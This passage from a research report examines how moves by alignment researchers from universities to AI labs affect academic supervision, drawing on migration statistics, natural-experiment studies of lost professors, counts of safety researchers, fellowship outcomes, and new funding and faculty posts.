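The estimate also includes only researchers who spent four years in academia before moving to industry and stayed there for the year of the move and the next three. Aaronson's stay at OpenAI was too short to qualify. The study has no estimate for doctoral students who leave early, such as Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, because they had not been in their programs long enough.

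For research staff at a frontier lab, 65% is probably too high. Many people in the sample went to employers that have no reason to publish research, whereas Hutter and Tom Everitt continued to publish at DeepMind. Nonprofits could be above or below the average. ARC puts much of its work on a blog, which a database of papers would largely miss, while MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most new results private. Companies can also prevent publication. Brad Carson, who chairs a political group backed by Anthropic, told Tiku, without naming the companies, that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers would not let them publish.

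Jurowetzki and colleagues measured influence by citations. They paired each researcher who moved to industry with one who stayed in academia, matching them on field, gender, publications, citations and number of years in the data. They gave the researcher who stayed a hypothetical moving date at the same point in their career. Citations to those who moved rose at first, then declined the longer they spent in industry. The initial rise suggests that a company's resources and reputation can help a researcher's work spread. But the two researchers in a pair could still differ in their ambitions, and those who stopped publishing were hard to follow.

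### Where new doctorates go

The Taulbee Survey collects data from computer science departments in North America on what their new PhD graduates do next, and Stanford University's AI Index has published the results for those who specialised in AI. In 2011, 40.9% took jobs in industry and 41.6% in academia. In 2022, 70.7% went to industry and 20.0% to academia.

The share of graduates entering academia can fall even if the number does not. If the number of graduates had slightly more than doubled between 2011 and 2022, as many would have entered academia in 2022 as in 2011. The academic share also includes postdocs and others who may never supervise a doctoral student, and some of the graduates who joined companies will return to academia. People who left their doctoral programs early are not counted in either year because they never received the degree.

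These figures predate the hiring surge that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They also describe a field in which companies were recruiting heavily for deep learning. Doctorates in alignment theory often come from mathematics or philosophy departments, which a survey of computer science departments does not cover.

### Professors who left in 2026

In 2026 The Atlantic counted at least 22 professors who had gone to AI companies, most of them on leave. The Information reported that departures had accelerated, according to 张's Chinese-language article *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. In July, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic.

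Many of these moves had nothing to do with safety. Jain had been working on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for small open models. The departures also include the three economists who joined Google and Anthropic. Chad Jones, one of the three, and his colleague Andrew Hall are away from Stanford's business school this academic year, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Jacob Tsimerman, by contrast, joined OpenAI's safety division. Nobody seems to have counted how many others moved into safety work.

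Twenty-two is also small compared with the usual number of departures. If 3.4% of about 12,000 academic AI researchers leave in a year, as the 2021 figures suggest, that is roughly 400 people. But most of those 400 are young and few are professors, so losing 22 people from the top of the profession could considerably reduce the supervision universities can offer. Koyejo, for example, had advised the Stanford doctoral student who developed Marin 32B, an open language model. When Koyejo joined Meta, it was unclear whether he would go on teaching.

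Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, described a cycle in which professors on leave learn things in industry that they could not have learned on campus, then bring them back to their students. He doubted that the cycle would continue. He expected most of his colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there, because he thought they would find it very hard to give up a company's computers and return to graduate students with little equipment. His guess is consistent with the 70% who stayed in industry in the employment records, but most of the 2026 leaves have not ended. His argument about equipment is also weaker for a theorist who mainly needs time and colleagues.

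### An illustration with 20 advisors

The possible effect of these trends depends on how advisors replace themselves. No one has published figures on this for alignment theory, so the numbers in the following example are invented, except for the two academic shares, which come from the AI Index.

Suppose a field has 20 advisors who produce 16 doctorates a year. Suppose also that half of the graduates who enter academia eventually become advisors, and that one advisor retires each year. If 20% of the graduates, or 3.2 a year, enter academia, 1.6 of them become advisors, and the field gains 0.6 advisors a year after the retirement. With the 2011 academic share of 41.6%, it would gain 2.3.

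| Academic share | New advisors a year | Retirements | Departures to labs | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41.6% (2011) | 3.3 | 1 | 0 | +2.3 |
| 20.0% (2022) | 1.6 | 1 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 41.6% (2011) | 3.3 | 1 | 2 | +0.3 |
| 20.0% (2022) | 1.6 | 1 | 2 | −1.4 |

The fall in the academic share slows the field's growth but does not stop it. In this example, the number of advisors would shrink only if the share fell below 12.5%. Two departures to labs each year are more serious, because they turn a gain of 0.6 advisors a year into a loss of 1.4. At the 2011 share, the field would still have grown slightly with the same two departures.

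The field loses much less when a doctoral student leaves before graduating than when a professor leaves. A student who would otherwise have graduated has a 20% chance of entering academia and then a 50% chance of becoming an advisor, so the expected loss is 0.1 advisors. Ten such departures would equal the loss of one professor, but the effect would come years later. This average would be too low for a student like Collin Burns, who already had a strong publication record.

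When a professor leaves, the field also loses the students they would have trained. Each advisor in the example produces 0.8 doctorates a year, so one who leaves 25 years before retirement would have trained another 20 people, two of whom would have become advisors. If the professor instead returns after two years at a lab, the field loses fewer than two doctorates, or none if colleagues take over the students.

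There are often many applicants for each professorship, but all of this assumes that universities have a post for every qualified person who wants one. If the number of posts is fixed, the field may lose nothing when someone leaves early, because another graduate gets the job. When a professor resigns, the loss depends on whether the department fills the vacancy with another alignment theorist or a specialist in another subject.

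## Natural experiments on what the loss of professors does to students and fields

When a professor leaves a department, its students may do worse than they would have if the professor had stayed. Comparing departments that lost professors with those that did not can mismeasure this effect, because companies tend to recruit from the best departments, whose students do well anyway.

Suppose 30% of doctoral graduates from a strong department become professors, compared with 12% from a weaker one. The strong department then loses several professors to companies and its share falls to 25%, while the weaker one loses nobody and its share rises to 14%. The first share fell by 5 percentage points while the second rose by 2, so the departures seem to have lowered the strong department's share by 7 points. The later figures alone wouldn't show this, because the strong department's share is still higher.

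This estimate is right only if the two departments would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A budget cut, for example, could drive professors away and also leave students with less support, and the 7 points would then include the harm from both. A natural experiment, in which an outside event removes the professors, makes this error much less likely, but nobody seems to have found one in alignment theory. The closest evidence comes from AI in general, mathematics in Nazi Germany and the life sciences.

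### AI professors and their students' startups

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022), Gofman and Jin used LinkedIn profiles to identify 211 tenured or tenure-track AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 joined companies and 62 founded startups, though 70 of the 211 also kept a university post. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. Those 40 accounted for almost 19% of the citations to AI professors at their universities, compared with about 5% for the people who left each year between 2005 and 2011. The true number of departures is probably higher, since the LinkedIn sample included only about 70% of the AI professors at the four universities where Gofman and Jin checked its coverage.

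They then looked at 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found AI startups. They wanted to know whether founders need expert knowledge of AI themselves or can hire people who have it. For each graduating year, they calculated what share of a university's AI professors had left four to six years earlier, before most of the students arrived, and what share had left one to three years earlier, when many of the students were enrolled. They compared each university with itself over time and allowed for general trends and changes in the department's ranking.

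Departures of tenured professors before the students arrived had the clearest effect. An increase of one standard deviation (the typical variation) in these departures was associated with nearly 5% fewer founders. The startups also raised 20% less early funding, or about $1.66 million less each.

One standard deviation here is a small change, equivalent to a department of about 28 AI professors losing one of them in three years. The average department had only seven, so losing one would be a change about four times as large. If the estimate holds for changes of that size, a university that would have produced two AI founders in a given year would produce about 1.5.

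Gofman and Jin found no clear effect when professors without tenure left. Such professors are less likely to supervise doctoral students, and some leave because the university has refused them tenure. The effect on the number of founders was strongest for deep learning professors and at the ten highest-ranked computer science departments. It was also clearer for founders with master's degrees or doctorates than for those with only a bachelor's degree. This pattern fits Gofman and Jin's main explanation, that students missed out on advanced knowledge.

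The professors chose to leave, so this was not a true natural experiment, and Gofman and Jin tested several other explanations. A local economic slump is an unlikely explanation, since 87% of the founders started their companies in a different city from their university. Good applicants might have avoided the affected departments, but the number of new doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships did not fall. Departing professors might also have hired their own students, who then had no reason to start companies. In that case, recent departures should have mattered most, but they mattered less than earlier ones.

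They also checked founders of other information technology startups, who should have suffered too if the whole university was in decline. The effect on the number of these founders was not statistically significant. But for earlier departures of tenured professors, the estimate was about three-quarters as large as the one for AI founders and much less precise, so a wider problem at these universities remains possible. The results on funding are more convincing, because the estimated effect of the same departures on funding for the other startups was close to zero.

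The damage also seems to depend on who replaces the professor. In *The AI brain drain*, Gofman (2021) reports that he and Jin found no detectable effect on the number of AI startups when universities hired someone with similar credentials. The effect was worse than average when the replacement came from a lower-ranked university or lacked tenure. Professors who kept a university post while working in industry did more harm than those who left completely. Gofman suggests that they could give students less attention and that the university could not hire a full-time replacement. He also notes that the most prominent professors were the most likely to keep a post, so their students had more to lose. These results come from follow-up work omitted from the main text of the 2022 paper, so they deserve less confidence than the others.

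*From Campus to Community Part Two* (Ruff, July 2026) cites the study to argue that a university that loses a senior researcher also loses the next ten people that researcher would have trained. That may be true, but Gofman and Jin counted startup founders and did not follow students who became researchers.

### Mathematics students in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934 it had dismissed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and the University of Berlin lost 5 of its 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. The dismissed professors were younger than those who stayed, and their recent work had, on average, four times as many citations.

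*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the dismissals to study all 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. Their careers had all ended by the time of the study, so Waldinger could see who had become a professor. A quarter of graduates from the ten best departments became full professors, compared with 12% of the others. But the best students often moved to Göttingen or Berlin for their doctorates, so this gap is partly a selection effect. The dismissals help separate the effect of department quality from that of student ability because the government dismissed professors for their ancestry and politics, regardless of their students' prospects.

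Waldinger scored each professor on the articles they published in leading journals between 1925 and 1932. He added up the citations those articles received over the following 50 years and divided the total by eight, the number of publication years. A department's quality was the average score of its professors. If three professors scored 1, 2 and 3, dismissing the best one would lower the average from 2 to 1.5, while dismissing the weakest would raise it to 2.5.

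Both kinds of change happened. Waldinger compared students in the same department before and after the dismissals, using only the changes in faculty quality that the dismissals caused. He also controlled for differences between graduating years and for the number of students per professor. The table gives his estimates for a one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality.

| Outcome for doctoral students | Average | Effect of higher faculty quality |
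|---|---|---|
| Published the thesis in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is very large, at more than half the average. If quality fell by one standard deviation in a department with 20 doctoral graduates, about two fewer of them would become full professors. Universities would therefore lose future advisors even if the department awarded as many doctorates as before. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), the dismissals did the most harm to the careers of students whose supervisors had been highly cited.

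Nazi rule also harmed students in other ways, but most of the highly centralised government's policies applied to every university, so comparing departments largely removes their effects. Many Jewish students had to flee, and they might have been more common in departments with Jewish professors, but Waldinger got similar results when he excluded them. His data include only people who completed a doctorate, not students who gave up after losing an advisor, so the total harm may have been greater.

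The effects also lasted because universities usually took years to replace the professors. The government had officially retired many of them, and the German states did not want to pay both a pension to the old professor and a salary to a new one.

Established researchers depended less on their departments than students did. *Peer Effects in Science*, which uses the same dismissals, finds that the quality of local colleagues did not affect professors' output, but the quality of their co-authors did. In his doctoral thesis, *Education and Mobility* (2008), Waldinger estimates that losing an average co-author reduced a scientist's output by about 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Because professors have contacts at other universities and students mostly rely on the people around them, a departure that does lasting harm to a department's students may have little effect on its other professors.

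### The deaths of eminent life scientists

In "Superstar Extinction" (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied how the premature and unexpected deaths of 112 eminent life scientists affected their co-authors. After a scientist's death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The effect depended more on how similar their research topics were to the scientist's than on whether they had worked in the same place. This suggests that the co-authors had relied on the scientist for ideas more than for daily contact.

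That study followed only the collaborators, so it did not show whether the whole field suffered. "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, used the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists to examine what everyone else in the field did. It defined a field narrowly, as a group of articles on closely related topics, and compared each one with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive.

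Collaborators published less in the field after the death, consistent with the earlier study. But other scientists published about 8% more. Their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and drew on different earlier research. Many of these scientists were new to the field and had apparently been reluctant to challenge its leader. Fewer newcomers entered fields where the dead scientist's collaborators still influenced grants and journals.

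The two studies are compatible, because a field can gain from new researchers while the old leader's collaborators publish less. The second study gives a strong reason not to measure a field's loss by adding up the lost work of those who left and the people around them. But it does not measure the effects on doctoral students, and a student whose advisor leaves halfway through a thesis gets little help from a newcomer who arrives three years later.

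### How far the findings apply to alignment theory

An alignment professor who joins a company or nonprofit can still write papers with academics and advise students from a distance. Most of the dismissed German mathematicians went abroad and could hardly supervise anyone they left behind. Collaborators should therefore lose less when someone like Marcus Hutter or Daniel Murfet moves. However, Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers who move to industry publish far fewer papers on average.

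Continued contact can also have disadvantages. If newcomers entered the life scientists' fields because the leader was gone, they may not enter a field whose leader has moved to a frontier lab and become more influential. Gofman's result on partial departures suggests that a professor who keeps a university post can harm students more than one who resigns, but it would not apply to a professor who gave them as much time as before.

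The field's small size probably makes each loss more serious. German mathematics departments had about seven professors on average, so students who lost an advisor could often turn to another mathematician. A university with an alignment theorist may well have only one, and if that person leaves, students may have to change their subject or university. Gofman and Jin could find no damage when a departing professor was replaced by someone with similar credentials, but such replacements are hard to find in a field with so few professors.

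New researchers can come from other subjects, as they did in the life sciences and at ARC. But universities would benefit only if professors in neighbouring subjects took up alignment theory and kept their posts, as Scott Aaronson has done in Texas. Funders strongly influence whether this happens. A funder as important as Coefficient Giving can bring in outsiders quickly, but it could also keep out people who disagree with its view of the field.

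Gofman and Jin's study of AI professors may be a fair guide to the harm from losing alignment theorists, even though theorists need less computing power than most AI researchers. Gofman and Jin found a significant effect only for deep learning professors, whose subject has come to depend heavily on computers, but they explain the result by the scarcity of people who could teach a new and difficult subject. Alignment theory has the same problem. The German mathematicians needed no computers, and their students still suffered badly. Needing less computing power does make it easier for professors in other subjects to start working on alignment theory, which should help the field recover.

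Startups are a poor measure of scholarship. Gofman and Jin would have counted a student who gave up research to sell image-recognition software, but not one who wrote a thesis on logical induction and became a professor. If the departures had led students to choose academic careers over startups, the result would have looked like harm. Their study is useful evidence that students learn things from AI professors that they do not easily learn elsewhere, but it does not estimate how many theses or future advisors a university loses.

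Waldinger measured published theses and professorships, which are much closer to what matters for alignment theory. His figures may be too high for students today, who can read preprints and watch lectures from other institutions and so have far more alternatives than a student in Göttingen had in 1934. But online material does not seem to replace a professor completely, because Gofman and Jin found their effect among students who already had free access to AI courses, research papers and code.

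## Counts of alignment researchers, trainees, papers and new university posts

Universities can lose professors and students every year and still end up with more alignment researchers if enough new people arrive. Most available counts cover all of technical AI safety, of which alignment theory is a very small part. The field also includes experiments on existing models, defences against misuse and tests for dangerous abilities.

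### How many people work on AI safety

In a comment on the forum post *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, Stephen McAleese gave 2025 estimates of 600 people in technical AI safety work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. The figures are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one.

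Ryan Kidd, who runs the training program MATS, estimates that the field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents, two to four times McAleese's total. McAleese looked for organisations that work on safety, checked their websites, LinkedIn pages and publications, and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety full time. This method leaves out people who do the same research in ordinary computer science departments.

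Suppose a professor spends one day a week on alignment and supervises three doctoral students who work on it full time, and a colleague spends half her time on it. That is five people but only 3.7 full-time equivalents. Someone who counts only people who spend most of their time on alignment would count just the three students, and someone who doesn't know that the group works on safety would count nobody.

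McAleese's list of technical organisations includes 16 active university groups, one of them a student team at Harvard. His figures for 2025, sorted by employer, are roughly as follows.

| Employer | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 131 | 21% |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 85 | 14% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 8% |
| Other nonprofits, companies and public bodies | 354 | 57% |

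The university figure is probably too low. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that the center had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 on the list. If McAleese undercounted every university group by the same proportion, universities would have about 236 people, a third of the total. He may have undercounted the labs too, since one reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed.

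Half of the 16 groups date from 2021 or later. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on *The Off-Switch Game*, went from a Berkeley doctorate to a professorship at MIT and now runs one of these newer groups, with about ten members. Universities lost at least two groups over the same period. Samuel Bowman's group at NYU closed in 2024, according to the list, and so did the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Bowman had left for Anthropic, but FHI closed because of a long conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had stopped it from hiring.

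The growth of the university total is harder to estimate. McAleese's model gives every organisation its present size from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind is credited with 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it was a new start-up. His estimate for 2016 rose from below 50 in the 2022 version to above 100 in the 2025 version. His growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year, is therefore rough and may be too low. He suspects that academic safety research has grown faster than the new organisations, but he has no separate count to confirm it.

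Only about 12 of the 620 technical researchers work at active organisations that he classes as theoretical. Four are at ARC. The other eight work on agent foundations, the branch of theory that includes logical induction, at three small organisations called Dovetail Research, CORAL and Orthogonal. None of these four organisations is a university group. MIRI's team would have added another ten, but it was disbanded in 2024.

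Some theorists are counted under other categories. Vincent Conitzer, who helped extend logical induction to decisions, leads a group of about eight at Carnegie Mellon that is listed under multi-agent alignment. Tom Everitt is presumably among Google DeepMind's 30, and Timaeus is listed under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A mathematician who writes one paper on alignment every two years would not be counted at all. Even if the real number of theorists is five times higher, it is about 60 people worldwide, so a few job changes could shift the split between universities and other employers.

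### Where trainees go

Most newcomers to the field now come through short fellowships run by nonprofits. MATS, the best known, pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for 12 weeks. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, it had trained 446 fellows in four years, and about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. The mentors listed there work at frontier labs, nonprofits and the UK AI Security Institute, and none work at a university. MATS alumni have co-founded several organisations, including Timaeus.

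MATS's most detailed published survey is from 2024 and covers people who took part between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 72 people replied, or 46% of the alumni. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and only one was working on making AI more capable.

Alumni who did not reply may have been less successful. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 reported doing alignment research. The true share would be between 36%, if no nonrespondents did alignment research, and 90%, if all of them did.

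MATS did not publish separate figures for labs, nonprofits and doctoral programs, and a student could choose the same answer as an engineer at Anthropic. But the written answers show that people moved both into and out of graduate study. One respondent had started graduate school at Oxford and was continuing research from MATS. Another had gone back to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. A third was about to join Anthropic and would "pause my PhD for the foreseeable future". Another had interested more people at their university in alignment, and their advisor was going to offer a course on safety.

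One in five respondents had a doctorate when they replied, and many of the others said they were pursuing academic careers. 68% had published alignment research during or after the program, most commonly as posts on LessWrong, which an academic hiring committee would probably not count.

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Of the 106 respondents it analysed by cohort, nearly two-thirds had published something since the program and about a third had a paper at a leading conference. These shares may rise, since recent fellows have had little time to publish. The employment figures are less useful because MATS's table has between 50% and 100% of each cohort working at a frontier lab and between 83% and 100% at an AI safety organisation, which is much higher than the range in its summary. Respondents were also unusually engaged with the program.

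A quick classification of profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, similarly found that roughly 80% were still working on AI safety. About 30 people, or 4.5%, had joined frontier labs in roles outside the safety teams. The total number who went to labs, including those who joined safety teams, must be higher.

The number of trainees is now very large for such a small field. Technical safety fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS received about 2,200 applications for the summer and made about 120 offers, some for a theory track. But employers have trouble finding senior researchers who can supervise the newcomers. Every professor who moves to a lab worsens this shortage for students but may ease it for the lab's own trainees.

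Fellowships may also bring people into universities. Someone who would otherwise never have considered alignment can spend a summer at MATS and then look for a doctoral advisor. If 5% of the 2026 fellows did this, at least 100 people would apply for doctoral places. Nobody has published the real percentage, and the applicants would need professors willing to take them.

### Who publishes safety research

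Universities look much stronger in bibliometric studies, but the results depend heavily on how safety is defined. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publications, counted about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022 in *The state of global AI safety research*, or 2% of all AI research. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford were among the institutions that published the most. Google led in the most-cited tenth of articles, followed by Stanford and MIT. But ETO included research on gender bias, explainable models and other subjects that have little to do with alignment theory.

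*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies with six leading universities. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, it classes 1,178, or one in eight, as research on safety or reliability. The comparison covers institutions that produce much of the best-known work, but it leaves out nonprofits such as ARC and all smaller universities.

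A narrower count covers the 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, between 2019 and the summer of 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of these papers (4.2%) as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. There were nine such papers in 2019, 48 in 2022 and 744 in 2025. In 2026 there were 999 before NeurIPS had taken place, which was 8.3% of the papers accepted so far that year.

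Much of this growth came from outside specialist safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. Some of the other 804 must have come from companies, and the search missed an estimated one connection in ten. Still, university researchers write most AI papers, so they probably account for a large part of the increase.

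Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers but led only 42. OpenAI's appear on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. MATS led the most papers of any organisation, with 48. Mila, a Montreal research institute with close ties to the city's universities, was second with 46. Lab researchers evidently often publish with people elsewhere, some of whom are students who need an experienced co-author.

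*What holds AI safety together?*, by a team of doctoral students in social science, maps co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. It reaches a somewhat different conclusion about frontier labs, finding that they produced a great deal of research but remained "surprisingly insular", while universities were the best connected to other institutions. A small group of researchers with several affiliations held the network together, and many of them had switched between academia and industry in mid-career.

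That sample is small. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together?* pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and suggested that universities might look central because fellowships borrow mentors from many institutions. If the finding holds in a larger sample, a professor with a dual appointment may do more for cooperation between universities and labs than a headcount shows, whatever the effect on the professor's students.

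None of these studies has a category for alignment theory. The nearest is agent foundations in the conference count, which has 27 papers in eight years, or 1.2% of the safety papers, compared with 657 for interpretability. Theory also appears under other headings, such as scalable oversight, which includes work on debate. The count also excludes work published outside those conferences, so it would miss "Cheating Death in Damascus" and ARC's blog posts.

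The 27 papers are too few to say whether theory has declined, since an increase from three papers one year to five the next could easily be chance. But most of the rapid growth in safety research has been in experimental work. A doctoral student who wants to publish at these conferences will find many recent papers on interpretability to build on and hardly any on agent foundations.

### Fellowships and grants for academics

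A few funders pay specifically for people to do alignment research at universities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, offers the Vitalik Buterin fellowships for doctoral students in AI existential safety, research on preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. A fellowship covers five years of tuition and fees. At universities in the United States, Britain and Canada it also pays a stipend of $40,000 a year, and there is $10,000 for research expenses. The funding makes it easier for a professor to admit a student without first finding the money, but the program usually supports only a handful of new students a year.

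The largest recent source of money is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. Its first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, with a maximum of £1 million. The average grant could pay a small group of postdocs and students for several years.

According to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*, the programme's original call asked for work in computational complexity theory, information theory and cryptography, as well as cognitive science and the design of tests. A complexity theorist can therefore apply for money to study alignment without leaving a university or learning to train large models. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* names Shafi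 Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, as a member of the advisory board.

*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that more than 800 applications for the funding came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. About one in 13 succeeded. It looks as though many more academics would do alignment research if someone paid for it, even if most of the proposals were weak or came from people who would work on anything that had funding. A second round was due to open in the summer of 2026.

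Start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams could apply for the £27 million as well as universities, and one recipient Griffin describes is LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. There is no public total for the university grants alone. If two-thirds of the projects were at universities and each supported two researchers, the first round would have paid for about 80 people. That would be a large addition to the 131 on McAleese's list, although some of the 80 may have been on it already.

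Some of the money comes from OpenAI, which has hired researchers from Berkeley, Toronto and Harvard. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) puts OpenAI's contribution at about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total. The contribution gives something back to universities in general, but not necessarily to the departments that lost people.

University research on safety depends heavily on one philanthropic funder. Coefficient Giving appears as a funder in the acknowledgments of 120 of the conference papers, and the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten. Grants end after a few years, and most of the people they support are students and postdocs. A grant can help an existing professor supervise more students, but it creates a new advisor only if a university later gives someone a permanent post.

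### New posts in philosophy

In the autumn of 2026, more than a dozen philosophy departments, including those at Purdue, Georgia Tech and the University of Illinois at Chicago, announced searches for tenure-track professors specialising in AI, according to *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026). Joshua Thurow, who chairs the philosophy and classics department at the University of Texas at San Antonio, told Palmer that he had never seen one area dominate hiring so much. He said that many departments struggle to get any post approved, and AI is the subject that excites university administrators.

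The trend began before 2026. Daily Nous' *AI in the Philosophy Job Market* found that posts for AI specialists had become more common and that junior posts had made up over half of them since 2015. In every complete year after 2016, advertised tenure-track posts equaled or outnumbered fixed-term ones. That is unusual in the current job market and suggests that departments expect to teach the subject long term.

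Many of the new professors may not work on alignment theory. Cameron Buckner, who has held an endowed chair in the subject at the University of Florida since 2024, told Palmer that the main questions are what it means to have a mind and what counts as knowledge. His department easily fills an undergraduate course on ethics, data and technology. Such courses could introduce many students to problems like the off switch, but a professor who teaches one may not want to supervise a thesis on functional decision theory.

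Suppose 12 of the searches succeed and three of the people hired would supervise doctoral work on alignment theory. In the earlier example of a field with 20 advisors, losing two professors a year to labs shrank the total by 1.4 a year. The three hires would offset about two years of that decline, or less if they already supervised such work at other universities.

Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge* (2026) cites the philosopher Charles Lassiter's finding that more than 20% of philosophy job advertisements now mention AI, and predicts "a lot of weak appointments" because few philosophers have real expertise in it. Gofman's work on AI professors gives some reason to worry about this, since departures did more damage when the university hired a replacement with weaker credentials.

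AI companies are recruiting from the same small group. Buckner told Palmer that technology companies had already hired half of his friends in the field. Times Higher Education's *Asia embraces philosophy and AI courses* reports that Google DeepMind hired Henry Shevlin of Cambridge and that, the next month, Anthropic hired Harvey Lederman, a professor at New York University, to work on training models to be aligned. Both kept their academic affiliations. Lederman's move matters more for alignment theory, but how much the university loses depends on how many students he still has time to advise.

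The London School of Economics has received $5.3 million for a new Global Priorities Research Group, according to *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, 2026). The group will mainly study the large-scale challenges of very advanced AI, along with basic questions about value and rational choice that overlap with decision theory. Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, who will lead it, both came from Oxford, so at first the group moves existing expertise between universities more than it adds new expertise. The money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that also provides most of Coefficient Giving's funds.

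The University of Toronto's philosophy department has started an Artificial Consciousness Initiative with a large grant from Longview Philanthropy. The initiative will study whether AI systems could be conscious, what people would owe them if they were, and the safety risks of more capable AI. Both groups are hiring postdocs. These posts are closer to philosophy of mind and ethics than to theorems about shutdown, but they let young philosophers work on AI at a university rather than a company.

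### People, advisors and open theory

Universities have more AI safety groups than in 2020, and the number of safety papers at the main conferences has multiplied. For AI safety as a whole, then, the counts don't support the claim that universities have been emptied of researchers. As with AI research in general, the field might have grown even faster at universities if companies had hired fewer researchers.

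The evidence that universities have too few advisors is stronger. Thousands of people finish training programs each year, whereas the known university groups have about 130 researchers, many of whom are students. But the number of newcomers has grown so quickly that the shortage could exist even if no professor had left. Departures make it worse, and the new philosophy posts will help only if enough of the new hires take on students in alignment theory.

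Open theoretical work was already scarce, with about a dozen people at dedicated theory organisations and 27 conference papers in eight years. The counts cannot show whether it has become scarcer. With so few people involved, a few theorists' choices about where to work and whether to publish probably affect the amount of open theoretical work more than the growth of the wider field does.

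## Arguments for leaving and for staying

Because there are so few alignment theorists, it helps to know why individual researchers leave universities or stay. Many have explained their choices publicly, but their explanations are weak evidence of their motives, because people want to believe they made a hard choice correctly and few will admit that they left for the money. Readers can still check whether the arguments are sound, regardless of who makes them.

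### The case against a doctorate

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an EA Forum post, is by someone who began a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany, became unhappy and unproductive, and quit. The writer says quitting turned out great, which gives them a stake in the conclusion, but calls the arguments "somewhat hot takes" and is less sure they apply outside Germany.

The writer's main complaint is that most academic papers have no effect on the world. People inside an AI company hear about safety problems as they arise and can use a solution immediately. Academics often have to guess which problems are important, and may first ask whether an idea would make a popular paper. They also cannot look inside the most advanced models and have little computing power, which regularly led the writer to drop ideas for experiments.

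Working conditions are another argument for leaving. Students spend months alone on a project, perhaps with one meeting a week with a supervisor who may not know the topic well. Their success then depends on peer review, which the writer compares to a random number generator. The degree takes three to seven years, which is a long time for anyone who expects AI to transform the world soon.

The post does not mention higher pay as a reason to leave, though others think money plays a part. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, says that computing power, data and the prospect of stock-market listings draw professors to the labs, according to The News International. She competes with the labs for staff, so she has some reason to stress advantages that Stanford cannot match. Sanders and Schneier (2026) suggest in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* that huge pay packages may lead experts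 on modest salaries to reconsider their careers.

### Which of these reasons apply to theory

Access to computing power is the weakest reason for a theorist to leave, since work such as defining a logical inductor does not require a large computer. When a reader of *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* asked about computing power, the author called it a "medium-sized deal" and named theory among the areas where it matters less. In *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, Bhalgat says that academic AI research has shifted towards theory and other work that does not need enormous training runs.

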